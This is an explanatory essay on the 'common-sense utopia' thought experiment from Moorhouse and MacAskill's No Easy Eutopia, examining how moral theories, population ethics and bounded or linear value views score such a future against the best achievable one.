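# The common-sense utopia: a thought experiment about why the best futures are hard to reach

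## The imagined future and the gamble that measures it

The common-sense utopia is a thought experiment about how good the long-run future could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a world that is peaceful, rich, free and happy, then argue that it might contain only a small part of the value humanity could have achieved. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher, and William MacAskill, a philosopher, work at Forethought, an organisation that studies how the transition to very capable AI might go. It published the essay on 3 August 2025.

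The essay is the second in a series of five. The first, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), distinguishes two ways of making the future go better, which are avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction and improving the futures in which humanity avoids them. MacAskill illustrates the difference with round numbers close to his own estimates. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, can expect a future 10% as good as the best it could achieve. Removing every threat to survival would add 20 percentage points of probability to a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best achievable value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 80% times 90%, or 72%. The comparison depends almost entirely on the 10% figure. If surviving futures tend to be nearly as good as possible, there is little left to improve, and the second essay uses the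 common-sense utopia to test whether they are.

### A future most people would accept

In the common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, about twelve times today's population. They live on Earth, or elsewhere if they prefer, and they are all "wonderfully happy". They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose from a wide range of groups and cultures to belong to. Science and technology advance without putting the world at risk. People settle conflicts by bargaining and no longer go to war. They have stopped destroying the environment and repaired it, so Earth is a natural paradise. Nobody suffers unnecessarily, and there is very little suffering among animals or "non-biological beings", which would include any conscious machines.

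The description leaves a lot open. Suffering is minimal but not absent. People may live beyond Earth, though the authors later assume this civilisation stays within the solar system. They don't say what its members believe about right and wrong, or what makes them so happy. Much of the later argument fills these gaps in ways that make the future worse.

Someone could look at this world and think that little of importance is missing, an attitude the authors call "easygoing liberalism". Easygoing liberals know that many moral outlooks demand things a rich civilisation might never provide, but they care mainly that people get to live the lives they want, and are "not too fussed about exactly what they choose". For them, material abundance and personal freedom are more or less enough.

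This optimist needn't think well of the present. "The common-sense utopia" gives the example of a person with serious chronic pain who is otherwise content with their work and relationships. When a fast and effective cure arrives, that person can sensibly say that their life is going badly now and that a nearly ideal life is within reach. Humanity might be in the same position, with abundance as the cure.

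On some conservative and religious views, by contrast, technological progress may continue to erode traditional or spiritually serious ways of life, even if everyone is happy. People who hold such views already think a great future is hard to reach, so the thought experiment is meant for easygoing liberals, who don't think this.

### From a gamble to a number

Saying that a future holds "most" or "little" of the achievable value requires a scale with two fixed points. The paper sets the top at a best feasible future, meaning one as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. That percentile comes from the probability distribution of an imagined observer who is much better informed than anyone today but still can't predict chaotic processes. This distribution isn't uniquely objective, but if the reader's own were used instead, the top of the scale would move whenever the reader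 learned something.

A future is near-best, or a "eutopia", if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%. Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 from Greek words meaning "no place". The Greek prefix "eu-" means "good" or "well", so a eutopia is a very good place that need not be perfect or unattainable.

The percentages come from a gamble. Let near-term extinction have the value 0 and a best feasible future the value 1. Take any future F and compare it, for certain, with a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability p and near-term extinction otherwise. The gamble's value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p. Now adjust p until the gamble is exactly as good as F. That p is the value of F:

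v(F) = p

MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, apply this to the common-sense utopia (finm is Moorhouse's username on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site). They compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. Intuitively, they strongly prefer the guaranteed utopia. Anyone who agrees must value the common-sense utopia above 0.1.

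That is still a long way from calling the common-sense utopia mostly great, which means holding that it is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Anyone who puts it below 0.5 must say that the coin toss is better, which many people will find hard. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* admits that its thesis isn't intuitively obvious, since it tells people to hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction over the guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. The paper also includes a gamble with only a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. Even that is far better than the common-sense utopia on theories that make value proportional to the resources used.

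On this scale, "half as good" means "as good as an even chance of the best feasible future". The number of happy people determines whether a future is half as good only given some further view about how that number matters. Someone could think that the best feasible future would contain a million times as many happy lives as the common-sense utopia, and still think the coin toss worse than the common-sense utopia. That person gives the common-sense utopia more than half of the best feasible value. The line at 0.5 has no special importance, since going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

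### What the scale takes for granted

The construction uses a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved about individual preferences, but applies it to how good outcomes are from an impartial standpoint. It works only for rankings that meet four conditions, and each condition conflicts with some serious moral views.

Completeness requires that of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a well-known counterexample from Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. They don't seem equal either, because then a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality doesn't require completeness, though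 most decision theorists do require that incomplete preferences can be completed without contradiction. Someone with incomplete preferences might find the common-sense utopia clearly better than a 10% gamble and clearly worse than a 95% one, but be unable to rank it against a 50% one. Their preferences would then give a range of probabilities instead of the single number the scale needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness "a very substantive assumption" and leave open how much their case would change without it.

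Transitivity is the condition that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. People reject it if they think a long series of small improvements can leave things worse than they were at the start.

The condition that matters most for this gamble is continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin calls "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. Suppose the continued existence of humanity trumps every further improvement in this way. Then the common-sense utopia for certain is better than any gamble that carries a risk of extinction, even one in a trillion, but worse than a best feasible future for certain. No p makes the gamble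 exactly as good as the common-sense utopia, so v is undefined. Some of the people who refuse the 10% gamble probably do so for roughly this reason, in which case their refusal doesn't place the common-sense utopia anywhere on the scale.

Independence says that mixing two prospects with the same chance of some third outcome leaves their ranking as it was. Some ideas about fairness conflict with it. If a benefit can go to either of two people and both results would be equally good, many would say that a coin toss is better than simply handing it to one of them, because the toss gives each a chance. Independence forbids this, since a mixture of two equally good outcomes can be no better than either. It also excludes anyone who gives the worst result of a gamble more weight than its probability. (Ordinary caution is allowed, and simply shows up as a higher value for the sure thing.)

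Some philosophers go further and reject the notion of impartial goodness. MacAskill suspects that even they need a substitute for it if they want to say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. That seems right, but a substitute that can rank two such different futures might not be precise enough to determine what probability of extinction is worth accepting for a better future.

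### Hoping for a gamble and taking it

Even if the coin toss is better than the common-sense utopia, it doesn't follow that someone ought to toss the coin. The authors distinguish between what one should hope for and what one should choose. A person might think the gamble more valuable and also think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. MacAskill says the series doesn't depend on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes.

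The separation answers the charge of recklessness, but it also makes intuitions about the gamble harder to use. A reader who recoils from a 90% chance of extinction may be objecting to the act of imposing it. A cleaner test is to ask which of the two prospects would be better news if humanity faced one of them through nobody's decision. Many people will still prefer news of the common-sense utopia, and only this preference bears on its value.

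On 11 August 2025, OscarD, a commenter on the essay's summary, raised two difficulties about the ends of the scale. One was that extinction need not be worth zero. The essay's formal definition of extinction covered any outcome in which the human population falls to nothing without a morally valuable successor, but a violent and painful end would be worse than zero, and a gentle decline over a million pleasant years would be better. MacAskill agreed, replying that the essay should at least have said "near-term extinction" and that an outcome worth exactly 0 would need a very specific description. The summary's phrase, extinction "in a few hundred years", still includes those centuries of life.

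OscarD also wondered whether, on an extreme enough view, most of the value of the future might lie in the best 0.01% of outcomes, above the point set at 1. MacAskill's reply didn't address this. Futures below the cut-off are worth at most 1 each, so together they contribute at most 0.9999 to the expected value of the future. The futures above it contribute 0.0001 times their average value, which exceeds that maximum only if the average is more than 9,999. Someone who holds this view should find "best feasible" a misleading label and be even less impressed by the common-sense utopia, which would achieve a still smaller share of the possible value.

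Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, opened a week of discussion of the series on the EA Forum on 20 April 2026, for which Moorhouse took questions. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned of a "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill measure value. He wrote that the joy, freedom and discovery in a future worth a minute fraction of the best would be entirely real, and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far, even though the low score makes that future sound barren or hollow. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might score very low too.

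### The size of the island

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future with sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the island is large, close and easy to see. It also helps if the ship has good navigation and heads for the island, or if the crew can send out smaller boats, so that not everyone has to arrive. *No Easy Eutopia* is only about the island, not about whether society will steer well or whether a few people with the right values could bargain their way to a good result.

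"No Easy Eutopia" measures how large a target mostly-great futures are by considering the futures in which humanity survives and supposing that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A moral view is "easygoing" if, under that view, mostly-great futures have a large share of the probability, and "fussy" if they have a small share, say less than 1%. "Easy eutopia" is the claim that the share is large, which the essay rejects.

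A reader named Rafael preferred to think of society as a ship that drifts through better and worse regions of the sea, with no particular destination. Moorhouse agreed that the image of the island can mislead. One can also ask how life is going on board, and the value of the voyage may depend on the route. The possible futures also may not divide neatly into one patch of success surrounded by failure.

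A small island is hard to reach by drifting, but a crew that knows where it is and wants to get there may still reach it. Similarly, even if the common-sense utopia and nearly every other future that arises by default fall far short of the best futures, it doesn't follow that humanity will probably fail to reach one.

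## Moral errors that a contented society might not notice

Most past societies had some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid ranks that people were born into. Often nobody, including the victims, clearly saw that these practices were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute them to the moral beliefs of the time rather than to a shortage of resources. If that's right, abundance alone wouldn't have ended them, and a very rich society could make grave moral errors of its own.

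"The common-sense utopia" argues that people today are also living through a "moral catastrophe". Its main example is animal farming, which makes tens of billions of animals a year live in misery and may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Someone who doesn't care about animals can probably find another example. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans can point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Many religious believers think most of the world follows the wrong faith or none.

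On these outlooks, the world has lost a large part of the value it could have had, but it need not be worse than extinction. The outlooks can't all be right, and some changes that would be repairs on one would be disasters on another. The common-sense utopia has also already dealt with several of the complaints by ending war and environmental destruction.

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) gives two reasons to expect such errors even when nobody can identify them. First, nearly every earlier society had serious moral blind spots, and we are in much the same position when we judge our own values. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Second, there are many ways to go wrong. Someone who is 95% confident about each of 15 independent moral questions should be only 0.95¹⁵,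 or about 46%, confident of being right about all of them. Williams thinks the real list is longer, and that many questions allow mistakes in both directions, such as punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. He applies this second argument even to a society arranged exactly as the reader thinks best, so it bears directly on the common-sense utopia.

For Williams, a moral catastrophe is serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term for any sufficiently large loss of value, even if few people are responsible. I doubt the historical evidence applies to this much broader definition, because slavery and conquest had victims whom people ignored, while a society that merely stays small may have no victims.

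Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had earlier argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the lack of a single element of what humans value could make a future nearly worthless. He imagined a mind that had almost every human value but did not dislike repetition, and so would replay one perfected experience until the end of time. Another mind might seek the feeling of discovery or love without caring whether it had discovered or loved anything, and a third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would do the most harm. He was worried about powerful minds that fail to inherit human values. The common-sense utopia has happy inhabitants and a variety of cultures, so any flaws in it must be less obvious than these.

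### Population size and average welfare

Whether a hundred billion very happy people is the right number depends on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for each person's lifetime wellbeing. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Critical-level views first subtract a positive amount c from each life, so that a life below c makes the world worse even if it is worth living:

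V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing. The simplest version, which MacAskill credits to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly as the population grows.

Suppose the same resources could support either a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or ten trillion people with a wellbeing of 2 each. On the total view, the larger population is twice as good, at 20 trillion against 10 trillion. With a critical level of 5, the smaller population is worth 9.5 trillion and the larger is worth −30 trillion. On Ng's view, the larger population is better only if a hundredfold increase in numbers raises the population function more than fiftyfold. Whichever population a society chooses, it makes an enormous mistake according to some view that philosophers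 take seriously.

The length of lives matters too. A future might contain many digital beings, minds that run on computers, that each perform one task happily and are then shut down. On a critical-level view, such short lives could each fall below the critical level c and give the future negative value. MacAskill and finm also cite "impossibility theorems", which prove that any theory of population ethics a society adopts must violate at least one of several conditions that each seem obvious.

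The inhabitants have little reason to complain about their small population. Extra people wouldn't make them better off, and people who never exist can't object. The thought experiment's stipulations don't rule out the problem either, because they include the small population. But calling it a moral error assumes that additional happy lives make the world better, which an easygoing liberal may deny. Someone who thinks morality is about improving the lives of people who exist, not creating more happy people, won't see the missing trillions as a loss.

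### Digital beings

A future society might treat digital beings as software that humans own, copy and delete. Even if these beings never suffered, their lives might be far worse than they could have been. Owning a being with moral status may also be wrong even if it enjoys its work. And if death is bad in itself, then shutting such beings down, or heavily altering the stored numbers that determine how they think, could be killing on an enormous scale.

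Giving digital beings full rights could also be a mistake. They could multiply much faster than humans, so if they had equal votes, they might soon control nearly everything. On a view that gives special importance to human values, almost everything worthwhile could then be lost. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse called this kind of view "humanity forever" and contrasted it with the view that the best futures must be radically different from humanity, perhaps even in who lives there. Both camps want to avoid obvious catastrophes from AI, but they may disagree deeply about what should happen afterwards.

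Humans who benefit from owning digital minds have a motive to believe that those minds are mere tools, and AI advisers with biased training could encourage the belief. The common-sense utopia allows only minimal suffering among non-biological beings, which rules out the worst version of this error. If its hundred billion free and happy "people" include every digital mind with moral status, it also rules out owning such minds. Otherwise, the description permits owning them, deleting them painlessly and giving them mediocre lives.

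A ban on suffering may also fail to protect what digital beings care about. In comments on the EA Forum, the researcher Carl Shulman suggests that many AI minds will care mainly about the outside world rather than their own internal states. A society could keep such minds free of pain and still override nearly everything they wanted.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. According to preference-satisfactionism, people's lives go well when they get what they want, in some suitable sense. Objective-list theories add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty.

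In ordinary life, these three accounts mostly have the same practical implications, since money, health and education usually make people better off on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the accounts to different curves through the same few points. The curves meet at familiar cases but can run far apart beyond them, and a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would face cases well beyond the familiar ones.

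Such a civilisation might fill its future with "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, that future loses almost everything of value. If the civilisation instead creates people who strive, learn and love, then on hedonism it wastes resources that could have produced far more bliss. Neither population would object, since the happiness machines would be blissful and the others would find their lives rewarding.

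People in the common-sense utopia are free and choose among cultures, and their science advances, so it isn't a world of happiness machines. But the description doesn't specify how much of their happiness comes from knowledge or friendship and how much from easier pleasures. The hedonist has a different complaint, that the same resources could have produced more pleasure. This depends on caring about the total and doesn't imply that anyone's life is bad. Shulman objects to purely hedonic views because they ignore many things people want for themselves. He would rather keep his memories, knowledge and autonomy than be forced to take pleasure drugs.

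### The resources of space

If AI speeds up industry enough, settlement beyond the solar system could begin within years or decades. The first settlers might claim nearly everything humanity can ever reach, because whoever arrives first at a star may be able to hold it indefinitely. The rules in force at the time could therefore have permanent effects.

A rule of first come, first served might leave most resources with the few people most able and willing to grab them. Dividing resources equally among everyone alive at the time would avoid that, but unless people could trade, many shares would end up with people who had no use for them or would use them harmfully. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, any widespread settlement is a catastrophe and most of the cosmos should remain a nature reserve. On views on which a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock,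 it would be catastrophic to leave most of the cosmos unsettled.

People living comfortably on Earth might hardly notice the choice of how to divide up the galaxies, because it concerns distant places and later generations would grow up with its results. But this case fits the common-sense utopia less well than the other three, since that civilisation stays within the solar system and never makes the choice. The only error it could make with the galaxies is to leave them unused, which is the population objection on a larger scale.

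### The rest of the list

A future society might also tolerate too much suffering for the sake of autonomy, ban the most valuable goods, make lives too alike or too unequal, use up resources too soon, bargain badly with civilisations it can't contact, ignore the possibility that it lives in a simulation, mishandle infinite value, or fix its values before reflecting on them. The utopia's stipulations limit or exclude some of these errors. Minimal suffering limits how badly the society can misjudge the trade-off between suffering and autonomy, although even minimal suffering is a serious loss if suffering matters enough. The variety of cultures excludes a world of identical lives. The description addresses the other errors only in part or not at all.

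Using up resources too soon shows how large such an error can be. Suppose a society discounts each successive year by 2% when it shouldn't. It would then accept one extra unit of value now in exchange for losing half a unit in every year from two centuries ahead, because the discounted losses add up to only about 0.44. Over a million years, the real loss is almost 500,000 units. (In the essay's own version the losses start after 150 years, when they still add up to about 1.2 units, so a society with that discount rate would narrowly refuse.)

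Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable views. A society obsessed with avoiding error could also become meddling and paranoid, and lose the openness that moral progress needs.

### Multiplying the factors

A long list of possible errors matters much more if one of them can ruin a future that is otherwise excellent. To show how this could happen, Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of N factors:

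V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

Each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One low factor is enough to make their product low. In the paper's example, factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

Each factor averages 0.5, so the product of N factors averages 1/2ᴺ. With five factors, the mean is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. The 99.9th percentile is labelled "best feasible", but the formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 here. A mostly-great future must therefore score at least 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures do.

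That percentage and the others in the table are new calculations from the model and don't appear in the essay. The table varies the two most important assumptions, that the factors are independent and that they multiply.

| How the five factors behave | Best feasible value | Share of futures at least half as good |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Moving together, multiplied | 1.00 | 13% |
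| Independent, averaged | 0.92 | 62% |

When all five factors move together, a future is mostly great if their common value is above about 0.87, which happens 13% of the time. If the factors are independent, the share of mostly great futures is about one-twentieth of that, which is below the 1% threshold for a fussy view.

A society's moral errors are probably partly correlated. A society that reflects carefully on digital beings is likely to reflect carefully on wellbeing too, and the same institutions may decide both. But self-interest could still corrupt one decision without affecting the others. MacAskill lists as an open research question how likely a society is to get most things right but something crucial wrong.

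The assumption that the factors in a future's value multiply matters even more than the assumption that they are independent. The paper supports multiplication by pointing out that personal wealth follows roughly the distribution one would expect if many factors multiplied. It also describes a person with severe depression whose life is otherwise going well, and whose wellbeing may be closer to the median than to the best lives. The depression example is persuasive about one kind of flaw, but it doesn't show that misallocating distant galaxies would spoil the happiness of people on Earth in the same way. Some of the errors on the list may subtract from a future's value and leave the other goods intact.

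The model also covers surviving futures in general, and the common-sense utopia starts with advantages that most of them lack. If its stipulations set three of the five factors to 1 and left the other two open, it would have about a 31% chance of being mostly great.

### If one repair isn't enough

Shulman argued, in a comment of 10 August 2025 on the summary by MacAskill and finm, that extreme fragility undermines the case for trying to improve the future. If value depends on getting many factors right, fixing one leaves the others wrong. Going from a ten-billionth of the best achievable value to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but the future is still almost worthless compared with the best. Shulman thought far more was at stake in worlds where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth would reliably lead people to good outcomes. In those worlds, the priority would be to prevent disruptions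 such as a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims.

MacAskill replied the next day that it depends on the number of factors. With a hundred, Shulman would be right, but with five he might not be. One could also make the difference in a world that had already got every other factor right, or improve all the factors together. In the model, perfecting one of five random factors raises the expected value only from 1/32 to 1/16. If the other four are already perfect, the expected value rises from 1/2 to 1, a gain sixteen times as large.

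It can help if the factors tend to be high or low together, even if none of them gets better on average. In the last essay of the series, MacAskill calculates that perfect correlation raises the expected product of five factors from 1/32 to 1/6. He points out the uncomfortable implication that a single decision-maker who might get everything right could be better in expectation than many who each get some things wrong. He advises caution with this argument because centralised power has a terrible record.

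Shulman's objection is about where effort does the most good, and MacAskill agreed that worlds in which people come to hold and act on the right values deserve special attention. The objection doesn't imply that the best futures are easier to reach by default.

### Why the best futures can seem close

If the target is so small, we need to explain why the common-sense utopia looks nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw an analogy with the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to improvements in their lives. Someone might think their life would be almost perfect if only they had a certain job, then get the job and find that life is better but still missing a lot. People who moved into the common-sense utopia might likewise get used to it and start to see how much better things could be. If this happened after each further improvement, they would eventually conclude that the best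 futures had been much further away than they first thought.

The comparison has limits, some of which the authors acknowledge. It suggests that people will always be able to see what is missing, but most of the flaws in this section don't make anyone discontented. Few people feel that their society would be better just for having more members. Future people might even alter their own preferences, and those of their children, to be fully satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

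If people reset their expectations after every improvement, they would still feel that much was missing even in the best feasible future. The treadmill is therefore as much a reason to distrust the later feeling that a great future is far away as it is to distrust the feeling that one is close.

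## How different theories of value score the common-sense utopia

If people can't trust their feelings about how close the best futures are, they can instead work out what each moral theory implies about the same imagined future. Moorhouse and MacAskill sort theories by how quickly the greatest achievable value grows as a civilisation gains resources. On linear views it grows in proportion to resources, and on bounded views it approaches a ceiling. They set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because these would justify a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. They also set aside views on which growth keeps slowing but never stops, because these have nearly all the problems of linear and bounded views.

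### Linear views

The total view is the standard example of a linear view. On such views, one can divide the universe into large parcels, value each separately and add up the results. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If the others contained nothing very good, an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

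The common-sense utopia does much worse, because it stays in one of roughly 10²² reachable star systems. Even if it made perfect use of that system, it would score only about 10⁻²². Its small size alone makes the score this low, so its inhabitants' moral errors hardly matter.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. Value per unit of resources would then have a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which a few extreme cases are worth far more than the typical one. Even a civilisation that spread out and filled every galaxy with happy people could therefore lose most of the achievable value, because it had not chosen almost exactly the right thing to fill them with.

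The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have fat tails, but none of these is valuable in itself. The essay quotes Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky on moments of joy worth years of ordinary life, but concedes that both were probably exaggerating. It also cites a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey compares two remembered experiences and doesn't measure how much value different minds could get from the same energy and matter.

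The better argument is that matter can be used in so many different ways that it would be surprising if many of them came close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that anyone unsure whether the tail is fat should have an expected distribution with a fat tail. This shows that a lot could be at stake in the tail, but the tail may still be thin, and many uses of resources may be nearly as good as the best.

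A linear view could be less demanding about scale if a utilitarian civilisation used its resources to look for a way of creating infinite value, or to bargain with civilisations elsewhere in the universe. It would try the most promising approaches first, so each additional galaxy would add less than the one before. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such a future would still need a very specific and unusual aim, and nothing in the common-sense utopia suggests that its people have one.

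### Bounded views

On a linear view, even a tiny chance of a near-best future can outweigh a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this fanatical, which is a reason to put a ceiling on value. A simple function shows how much depends on where the ceiling goes:

f(x) = x / (1 + x)

Here x is the amount of good in a future, measured in star systems as good as the common-sense utopia. The function has a ceiling of 1. One such system gives a value of 0.5, nine give 0.9, and 10²² give almost exactly 1. The function is only an illustration, and the essay's argument doesn't depend on it.

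Suppose first that the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole. If nothing of value exists elsewhere, the common-sense utopia scores 0.5. If there is already one equally good alien civilisation, humanity starts further along the curve, and the utopia achieves only a third of what humanity could still add. With a hundred such civilisations, it achieves about 1%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are very likely vast numbers of them, since the universe is much larger than the part we can observe. If they greatly outnumber the systems humanity could reach, everything humanity might do covers such a short stretch of the curve that it is practically straight, so the utopia's score is back to about 10⁻²².

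The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. It then matters how goods and bads combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to put each through the function separately, with g for goods and b for bads:

V = f(g) − f(b)

A civilisation with 10²² good systems and a single bad one, as bad as the common-sense utopia is good, has a value of about 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, which is just short of mostly great. The bad system's share of the civilisation is about one part in 10²². The same share of the world's wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. If bads have no ceiling, the one bad system cancels all the good, and the civilisation is worth about as much as extinction.

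The common-sense utopia does well under separate scoring. If its "minimal" suffering amounts to a hundredth of a system, it scores about 0.49. A civilisation with the same proportion of suffering at every reachable star scores about 0, because its goods and bads are both near their ceilings. Large futures therefore need a much smaller proportion of suffering to score well than small ones do. If no large civilisation could realistically keep its bads below one system, the best feasible future would be worth less than 1, and the utopia would score even higher.

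A reader of the summary by MacAskill and finm found scoring goods and bads separately implausible, partly because it's unclear whether to count moments, whole lives or galaxies as good or bad. The choice affects the totals, since a wonderful life with some pain in it adds to both if moments are the unit, but only to the goods if lives are.

The alternative is to subtract the bads before applying the function:

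V = f(g − b)

Now the civilisation with one bad system scores about 1, and even one with a large fraction of bads can be mostly great. This is the easygoing view that the optimist needs, but it has a strange consequence that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". A civilisation in which an enormous number of good systems exactly balances an equal number of terrible ones is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one more star raises the value of the whole future to 0.5.

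| Future | Linear | Scored separately | Netted first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² good systems, one bad | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| Half good, half bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half good, half bad, plus one good | 10⁻²² | about 0 | 0.5 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill have two other objections to the netted view. One is that it violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the rest of the universe contains no good systems or ten. Option A adds ten systems either way, for a total of 10 or 20. Option B adds 21 if there are none elsewhere and one if there are ten, for a total of 21 or 11. B gives the universe better prospects, since 11 beats 10 and 21 beats 20. But if the ceiling applies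 to humanity's contribution, A is worth f(10), or 0.91, and B is worth only the average of f(21) and f(1), or 0.73.

The other objection is that such views may favour extinction. If goods have a ceiling and bads don't, the worst feasible future could be around 10²² times as bad as the best is good. A chance of about one in 10²² of the worst future would then cancel out a near-certainty of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow an exception if aliens would settle our part of the universe in humanity's absence and might do worse. Giving bads a ceiling too avoids this problem, but then in a world already full of suffering, it could be right to risk adding vastly more suffering for an even chance of making up for what already exists.

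Both objections also apply to separate scoring with a ceiling on humanity's contribution, which violates stochastic dominance too and has the same trouble with very bad futures. Scale tipping is the only objection specific to netting. Most of the case against the easygoing view therefore applies to low ceilings in general, and it is persuasive only to the extent that one is willing to accept the fanaticism of linear views instead.

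A higher ceiling on value doesn't support the optimist's case. If it takes a million good systems to get halfway to the ceiling, the common-sense utopia scores about one in a million. A ceiling that high also no longer fits the intuition that made a ceiling attractive.

The same reader proposed avoiding scale tipping by multiplying average welfare by a concave function of population size. In the balanced civilisation example, one extra good system among a vast number barely changes the average or the population, so the future's value stays close to 0. MacAskill recognised this as Ng's variable-value view with a change for negative worlds, and agreed that it avoids the problem. But he replied that the view must still apply to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look very good in expectation.

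This view also violates separability, the principle that which option is better shouldn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, an article on a related averaging view, discusses the standard complaint that the value of creating someone today would depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. The reader accepted these as important weaknesses.

Ng's view may also be fussier than this exchange suggests, because its function limits how much value a larger population can add but not how much higher average welfare can add. If the best feasible future had ten times the average welfare of the common-sense utopia, a utopia that would otherwise score 0.5 would score 0.05, and no increase in its population could make up the difference.

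### The Saturation View

MacAskill has since proposed a bounded view with a different reason for its ceiling. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (draft of 24 April 2026), based on his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds. In one, a vast population leads very good and very different lives. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. Total, average and critical-level views all favour the second world because the copies have more wellbeing, but MacAskill thinks the varied world is better.

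On his view, types of experience form a landscape in which similar types lie close together. Each good experience adds intensity at its own location and nearby. A function with a ceiling turns the intensity at each point into "illumination", and the value of a world is its total positive illumination minus its total negative illumination. The draft's toy version has nine cells in a square and calculates each cell's illumination as x/(x + 1), which stays below 1. Copies of one type can light at most six cells, so their value stays below 6 however many there are, while a varied population can approach 9.

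On this view, a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first, and the value added by each new life falls noticeably only after there are an enormous number of near-duplicates. For small or varied populations, its results are therefore close to those of the total view.

Although this view puts a ceiling on value, MacAskill wrote that if it is right, eutopia "really is a very narrow target". The comment appears in a follow-up to *The Saturation View* that replies to comments on the draft. A future full of joyful and diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of possible value if all those lives were human-inspired and none were alien or AI-like.

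MacAskill doesn't score the common-sense utopia, but its score is probably tiny. The draft suggests that getting close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If the utopia lasted a billion years and people lived for a century each, it would contain 10¹⁸ lives. Even if no two were at all alike, they would cover only about a millionth of 10²⁴ forms. This is a rough inference, and it counts lives, whereas MacAskill leans towards counting experiences. It also depends on how finely we distinguish one form from another. If the distinctions are coarse enough, a wide range of human cultures might cover a good part of the possible forms.

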